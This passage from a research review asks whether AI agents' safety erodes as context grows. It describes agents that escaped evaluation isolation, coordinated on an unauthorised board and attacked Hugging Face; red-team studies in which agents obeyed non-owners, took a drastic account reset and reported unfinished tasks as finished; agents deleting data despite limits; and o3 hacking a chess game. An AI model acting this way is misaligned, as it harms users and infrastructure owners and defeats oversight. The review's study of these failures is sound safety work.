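It also doesn't separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of its content. Someone who keeps talking about a crisis may disclose more, ask more directly, or argue with the model's replies. In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, the latest message seemed to matter much more than the accumulated context, and the same could be true here. OpenAI also identifies a separate fault, in which the classifiers that block harmful replies underestimate how serious the content is.

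OpenAI later reported that an updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. That figure can't show how much less reliable the model is in long conversations without a comparable figure for short ones. OpenAI also cautions that error rates in its tests of sensitive conversations don't represent average traffic, because it designs those tests to remain difficult.

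Long context can also help a model recognize danger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to detect risk that emerges over time. A model that reads only the latest message could miss a danger that is obvious from the whole conversation.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The hardest case to classify is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, where the task is to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, and many then attacked Hugging Face's systems.

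Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

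No outsider attacked the agents, and no human told them to attack Hugging Face. But their assigned task was hacking, which is hardly ordinary work. The instructions limited them to exploiting one intended weakness in the assigned target, and they did not stay within that limit.

The agents also supplied much of the text that influenced them. In one exchange, an agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Other agents recruited peers for risky experiments, sometimes under considerable pressure. The context therefore became adversarial although no outside adversary had built it. It would be misleading to count the incident as either benign accumulation or an attack on the models.

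Wijk and colleagues describe transcripts that were often many millions of tokens long, and OpenAI reports that some agents took greater risks as they used more reasoning effort. Both findings are consistent with erosion. But the agents with impossible tasks also had the most reason to keep going and to cheat, so length and motive rose together. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board.

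Several findings suggest that context length was not the main cause:

- Attempts at complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, so part of the tendency was probably in its weights before the evaluation began.
- Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was spreading, more than 90% quickly joined in. That looks more like a response to what they read than a slow decline.
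- In a later test based on ExploitGym, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt.

Some agents drifted from their goals. One wrote that its work had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary", and others stopped reasoning about what would help with their own task. Many also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, so they had not simply forgotten the limits, and a few refused to take part.

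To separate length from the other causes, investigators would need to compare agents with the same task at different points in a run, including agents that never joined the board. Wijk and colleagues worked with about 1,300 transcripts, selected for signs of intrusion or contact with the board, from the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to read the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

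### Two weeks with agents in a laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues let twenty AI researchers interact freely for two weeks with OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and the ability to run commands. They encouraged the researchers to try to break the agents. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

The study reports eleven cases. The failures include disclosing sensitive information, obeying people who did not own the agent, and reporting unfinished tasks as finished. These failures can't be counted as evidence about ordinary use because the participants used impersonation, social engineering and planted instructions.

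In the first case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked it to keep a fictional password secret, then to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. When the researcher kept pressing, the agent offered to reset the email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved this twice. The agent carried out the reset and lost access to its mail, a disproportionate way to protect a secret. No one had asked for a reset at the start; the agent proposed and carried it out under deliberate pressure from a tester.

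A benign episode occurred during the setup period. The owners told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, but no one specified when it should stop, and it repeatedly answered messages it had already answered. The owners first had the agent devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread messages. The repeated replies were a nuisance and could be expensive in another setting. But the agent was following an incomplete instruction, and nothing suggests that it had lost a safety rule.

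Unlike OpenAI's persistent model, the agents rarely worked on their own initiative. They usually asked humans for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act autonomously.

The two-week study is a weak test of accumulated context because the conversations, tasks and software changed throughout. Shapira and colleagues did not aim to estimate failure rates. They argue, correctly, that a single counterexample can demonstrate a vulnerability. The setup was also unusually permissive, with unrestricted command access and several users per agent, contrary to OpenClaw's security recommendations.

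### Whether safety "always" vanishes

Moltbook is a forum restricted to AI agents, and Shapira and colleagues report that 2.6 million agents registered in its first weeks. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* claims that safety always vanishes in self-evolving agent societies, which is far broader than any of these cases could support. More precisely, it argues that no agent society can continuously improve itself, stay completely isolated from human correction, and remain as safe as it started, all at the same time.

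The theory describes a repeated training cycle. In each round, the agents produce text, an internal filter may discard some of it, and every agent is retrained on the rest. Let π\* be the ideal distribution of outputs by human safety standards, and Θ_t the parameters of all the agents in round t. Isolation means that the next round's parameters can depend on π\* only through the current ones. A standard result called the data processing inequality then gives

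I(π\*; Θ_(t+1)) ≤ I(π\*; Θ_t)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much the parameters reveal about the standard. The intuition is that a copy of a copy can't contain more information about the original than the first copy did.

But the inequality implies only that the information does not increase, so it could stay the same forever. The information also does not measure compliance, because an agent that reliably did the opposite of what a standard required could carry as much information about the standard as one that complied.

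The paper also argues that sampling could cause rare but important safe behaviours to fade, because text that doesn't appear in a round's training data gets no direct reinforcement. This is a reasonable worry about models trained on their own output, but it still doesn't establish "always", because the theory allows the agents to filter their own text. If they can still recognise and discard unsafe outputs, the text they retrain on will be safer than the text they produced, without outside help.

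The measure of safety causes a further problem. The paper uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the ideal distribution from the agents' distribution P_t:

D(π\* ‖ P_t) = Σ π\*(z) log [π\*(z)/P_t(z)]

Here z is a possible output. If an output has nonzero probability under the ideal but the agents never produce it, the divergence is infinite. By this measure, a society of agents that posted only accurate weather reports would be infinitely far from safe, even though it would harm nobody.

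The Moltbook case study identifies three kinds of failure: shared false beliefs, progressive jailbreaking as contexts grow, and repetitive conversation. Only the second is clearly about safety in the sense used here, and the paper attributes it to extended context windows. The case study doesn't test this theory, which is about retraining, because reading and writing posts on a forum doesn't change a model's weights.

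Moltbook also isn't isolated in the way the theory requires, because people set up the agents and can tell them what to post. Humans initiated most of the agents' actions in Shapira and colleagues' laboratory, and if the same is true of Moltbook, some of the alarming posts may be ones a person asked for. Human involvement could also make posts safer. Either way, the forum can't show what a closed society of agents would do.

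The case study has no control group, such as the same models working outside the forum or reading an equal amount of harmless text. It therefore can't separate the effect of the agent community from the models' ordinary behaviour or their owners' instructions. The paper also reports declining safety in two closed systems of agents, but two examples can't show that safety must decline in every such system.

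The paper's milder claim that "safety cannot be presumed to be a conserved quantity" in these systems is much easier to defend. Developers who retrain agents on the agents' own output should check whether the agents remain safe.

### From single cases to causes and rates

The Replit and OpenClaw cases show that agents can do damage without an attacker. In both, well-meaning users set explicit limits, and the agents deleted data anyway. Lemkin recovered his data in the Replit case, but the GitHub case shows that some consequences can't be undone, because other people were already using the published method.

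These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody knows how many comparable sessions went well. Collections such as the Agent Incident Registry have the same limitation.

The cases also can't establish that long contexts cause failures. Developers give agents their most ambitious tasks in long sessions, often with more access, so many of the worst failures would come from those sessions even if context length had no effect.

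Replaying incidents could provide better evidence. OpenAI has already rerun a small set of earlier deployments to test its new safeguards. Investigators could similarly restart an agent just before its unsafe action, with either the full history or a shorter one that keeps all the rules and relevant facts. OpenAI notes that replays don't always reproduce the original behaviour, so each version would need many runs.

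## How much of the evidence comes from attacks

About four-fifths of the records in the Agent Incident Registry involve a real or hypothetical attacker, but those records account for only about half of the cases in which someone was harmed. Surveys of agent security focus even more heavily on attacks, partly because of how researchers search for papers. The evidence for the general claim that safety weakens as context accumulates is narrower still, and hardly any of it comes from agents doing ordinary work.

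### What the registry contains

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. A search of 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability advisories, threat reports, academic papers and the press, produced 602 candidates before duplicates were merged. The registry records how each event became public and whether it caused "realized harm", meaning that a real party suffered a real consequence.

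In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in the message. Kumar and colleagues count this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer, whereas they count Replit's deleted database as realized harm.

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
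| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Failures with no adversary make up 19% of the records but 47% of those with realized harm. The 19% is low mostly because of what people publish. A security researcher can report a weakness before anyone exploits it, and 197 of the 199 responsible disclosures involved no realized harm. An agent that almost deletes the wrong folder seldom makes the news, so failures with no adversary usually reach the registry only after they have done damage.

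The 47% is a better guide to where harm comes from, but it is also biased. Some victims never notice an attack, and people whose agents cause minor problems rarely write about them. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail.

Nearly half of the no-adversary failures (44 of 92) also have nothing to do with language models. They involve robots and vehicles in the registry that run on other kinds of software. The figure of 44 comes from subtracting one set of published totals from another. In ten more failures, the AI system did not act itself. That leaves 38 failures by generative AI systems that acted, out of 336 records of such systems (11%). Of the 81 cases in that group with realized harm, 34 (42%) are among these 38 failures.

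Even these shares depend on who publishes the most. One independent security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. Without that site, the no-adversary share would rise from 11% to between 13% and 15%.

One curator assigned each label or made the final decision on it, and a second person reviewed the labels while able to see the first set, so the review doesn't show whether an independent team would sort the records the same way. Kumar and colleagues also work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they declare this as a conflict of interest.

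The registry's biggest limitation for claims about alignment collapse is that it appears to have no way to record context length. The fields that Kumar and colleagues describe cover the type of system, how independently it acted, what triggered the event and which safeguards were in place. They do not cover how long the agent had been running, how much text it had read or whether compaction had occurred. The closest category is corrupted memory or context, which concerns the content of the text rather than its length.

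The registry's attacks provide just as little evidence about the effect of context length. The Copilot attack needed only one email. The registry shows that agents can do harm without an attacker, but neither its attacks nor its other failures are evidence of erosion.

### Tests and surveys built around attacks

Kumar and colleagues also compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of tests for prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. InjecAgent combines 17 tools that a user might call with 62 attacks, for a total of 1,054 cases. Every case contains an attacker's instruction, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database when no attacker is involved.

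This is a fair warning to anyone who treats a good InjecAgent score as proof of general safety. But a prompt injection test would naturally consist of attacks, and one test suite can't represent all the others. OpenAgentSafety, for example, includes well-meaning users whose agents cause harm through carelessness.

Surveys of the research show a similar concentration. Shahriar and colleagues reviewed 86 papers on threats to agents, 74 of which describe how an attack reaches the agent. A paper can use several routes:

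| Route into the agent | Papers |
|---|---|
| User's request or system prompt | 42 |
| Tool responses | 24 |
| Observations of the environment, such as web pages | 20 |
| Retrieved documents | 17 |
| Messages from other agents | 5 |
| The agent's review of its own output | 0 |

The most popular route is also the least typical of long agent sessions, where most of the text comes from tools, files and the agent itself. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that researchers favour it because they can test it without tools, stored memory or a second agent.

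A security survey will naturally find attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) searched for papers by combining terms for agents with terms such as "attack", "jailbreak", "poisoning" and "vulnerability". The search also included "safety" and "trust", but a study of an agent that forgets an approval rule could easily use none of these words.

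Papers can also classify failures with no attacker as attacks. Shahriar and colleagues discuss reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, in their section on attacks that manipulate agents. One of their examples is OpenAI's o3 model, which was instructed to win against a strong chess engine and hacked the game environment in 88% of runs, though nobody had told it to cheat.

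Chu classifies 116 papers by the delay between when an attack is planted and when it causes harm. Some papers fall into more than one category, so there are 144 classifications. In 105 of them, the harm follows within the same session. Only 18 are in the class that includes gradual drift with no attacker. That class also covers backdoors in a model's weights, so at most 18 of the papers study such drift.

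### Where the general claim leads

Surveys can generalize findings about attacks to all agents. Three recent surveys claim, in some form, that safety weakens over long use, but the studies they cite for this mostly address narrower questions.

Shahriar and colleagues write that "the refusal signal weakens as context accumulates" and cite three studies. In the first, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put long, harmless reasoning around harmful requests. As the reasoning got longer, a smaller share of the models' attention went to the harmful words, and the models refused less often. The attack success rate rose from 27% to 80% on one model and reached 94% to 100% on four others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

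The second study, *When Refusals Fail*, placed neutral filler around harmful tasks. It only partly fits the claim, because one of the two models that Shahriar and colleagues mention refused more often as the filler grew longer. The third, a 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues (not the team behind *OpenSkillRisk*), found that models attend most to the beginning and end of a long text. This supports the idea that a model may overlook an instruction in the middle, but which parts of a text a model attends to is not a measure of its safety.

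Shahriar and colleagues argue that the agent loop produces the same conditions, because tool outputs pile up and the original instruction ends up in the middle of the context. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from padded prompts, not running agents.

Zhao and colleagues' mechanism may also not apply to ordinary work. Their models overlooked harmful words in a request, but a request to fix a failing test contains none. The same loss of attention could affect a rule such as "do not deploy without approval", but researchers would have to test that separately. Gamage's experiment with formatting rules came closest to such a test, and its results were mixed.

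Chu warns that agents with long-term memory can drift from their intended behaviour over hundreds or thousands of interactions. The only figure given is a significant divergence after about 1,000 interactions, from simulations that Chu attributes to *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026). Chu treats this figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate because real inputs may vary much more or less than simulated ones.

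That figure needs more caution than Chu gives it. Lam and colleagues describe their proposal as "a conceptual governance architecture" and list their contributions as a classification of memory systems, an analysis of how memory fails, design principles and a discussion of trade-offs. Neither that list nor the abstract mentions a simulation, so anyone citing the 1,000 interactions should first find out where the number came from.

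Lam and colleagues are mainly concerned that an agent's memory becomes corrupted. This can happen without an attacker, for instance when an agent distorts a fact by repeatedly summarizing it. Such distortion resembles compaction more than a gradual loss of values. Even a real simulation of such drift would show only what follows from its assumptions, because it would not involve observing a deployed agent.

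Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) write in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that safety "degrades in multi-turn, especially tool-mediated, settings". They cite five studies for this and closely related claims. Three have "jailbreak" in their titles. Kasneci and Kasneci cite the fourth, *CoSafe*, when describing how adversaries spread a harmful goal over several harmless-looking turns. The fifth, *Unsafer in Many Turns*, is a benchmark for agents that use tools, and it isn't clear from the title whether the users in it make harmful requests.

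Kasneci and Kasneci say that some of this evidence comes from red-teaming, in which researchers play the attacker, and that it doesn't estimate how often deployed systems fail. Their graph of safety drifting over time is schematic and not based on measurements. But they propose measuring this kind of decline by how often safety boundaries survive adversarial interactions of 50 or more turns. A developer who adopted this measure would learn more about attacks but little about ordinary work, though Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend measuring safety over time in realistic workflows.

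This is how the nine cited works divide:

| Who makes the general claim | Attack | Neutral filler | No adversary | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahriar and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chu | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kasneci and Kasneci | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Zhao and colleagues' study could be classed as neutral filler instead of an attack because the added text is harmless, but that would add little support for the general claim. The study of attention and the framework for memory are the only two works with no adversary, and neither shows an agent becoming less safe during legitimate work. Unless *Unsafer in Many Turns* does, none of the nine works supports the claim for ordinary use.

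### A tally of the experiments

The experiments discussed so far are less one-sided. The table covers 24 studies that compare models after different amounts of earlier text or examine what happens when compaction shortens the context. A study appears in every column that fits one of its tests.

| | Someone seeks harm or pushes the model toward failure | Neutral filler around a harmful request | No adversary |
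|---|---|---|---|
| Context grows, nothing removed | Wolf; Arora; Anil; Ackerman and Panickssery; Kim; Bullwinkel; Salmani and Lewis; Owiredu-Ashley; *TAF-MED*; Arike; Menon; Geng; Gamage | Kim; *When Refusals Fail*; *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* | Gamage; *COVENANT*; *Prompt Design at Scale*; Dongre; Arike; Lu; Geng; Wang |
| Compaction | Chen | None | Chen; Salle; Wang; Ying; *The Compaction Cliff* |

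The tally leaves out studies such as *SafetyDrift* and *Overeager Coding Agents*, which provide no evidence on whether an agent's caution changes as its context grows. It also involves some judgement, such as whether the users in *TAF-MED* count as seeking harm. More importantly, the studies counted are a chosen set covering both kinds of accumulation, not a sample of the research, so the tally can't show what share of the field's research is about attacks.

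Twenty of the 24 studies let the context grow without removing anything. Of those, twelve tested only harmful requests or deliberate pressure, five tested only conditions with no adversary, and three tested both. Eight studies therefore included conditions with no adversary, which seems like a reasonable amount of evidence on erosion in ordinary use.

The evidence is much weaker when judged by what the eight studies measured. Gamage counted formatting mistakes, and *COVENANT* counted errors in following a procedure. Other outcomes include stock purchases, political opinions, refusals to answer questions with a false premise, and how far a model had moved from its usual character. Lu and colleagues produced a clearly harmful conversation, but only in a single staged case study.

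Only Wang and colleagues ran an agent many times without an adversary and counted how often it took a clearly unauthorised and potentially damaging action. Their inbox agent deleted no emails before compaction. So in this set of studies, every repeated measurement that shows refusals or other safety behaviour weakening as text accumulates comes from a study in which someone sought harm or applied pressure.

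By contrast, four of the five compaction studies had no adversary, and the fifth, Chen, ran tests both with and without one. The evidence that agents lose written rules therefore depends very little on attacks.

### Why attacks dominate

Attacks are much easier to study than ordinary failures. If an attack succeeds half the time, a researcher can collect about 50 failures from 100 short conversations, perhaps in an afternoon. Ordinary failures may be so rare that an agent would have to do an enormous amount of work to produce as many.

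Suppose an agent does something unsafe once in 10,000 steps early in a run and twice in 10,000 steps later, so its risk doubles. To detect this, a researcher might record 100 early steps and 100 late ones from each of 2,000 runs. That would yield about 20 early failures and 40 late ones, just enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

Ordinary failures are also harder to recognise than successful attacks. Someone who designs an attack decides in advance what counts as success, such as a working set of instructions for a weapon. Automated judges can then check for that result, although they sometimes make mistakes. Whether an agent should have deleted a particular folder depends on what the user wanted, and the user may never have said.

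Researchers can use fewer resources by searching for failures or setting traps, as Jones and colleagues and Qu and colleagues did. These methods can find failures that occur without an attacker, but they can't easily measure how common those failures are.

Reporting practices add to the imbalance. A security researcher who finds a weakness can report it to the vendor and often get an identifier for it in a public database, and the registry drew on such databases. Nobody issues an identifier when an agent removes the wrong files during a cleanup. Kumar and colleagues also note that people seldom report safeguards that worked, so a long run in which an agent followed every rule usually goes unrecorded.

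The best evidence about ordinary use is in logs that companies keep private. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's warning about long ChatGPT conversations, for example, because they can't see the conversations. Salle and colleagues had only 44 real coding sessions to examine. A company can publish jailbreak test results without exposing customers, but logs of ordinary sessions contain customers' source code, emails and medical questions.
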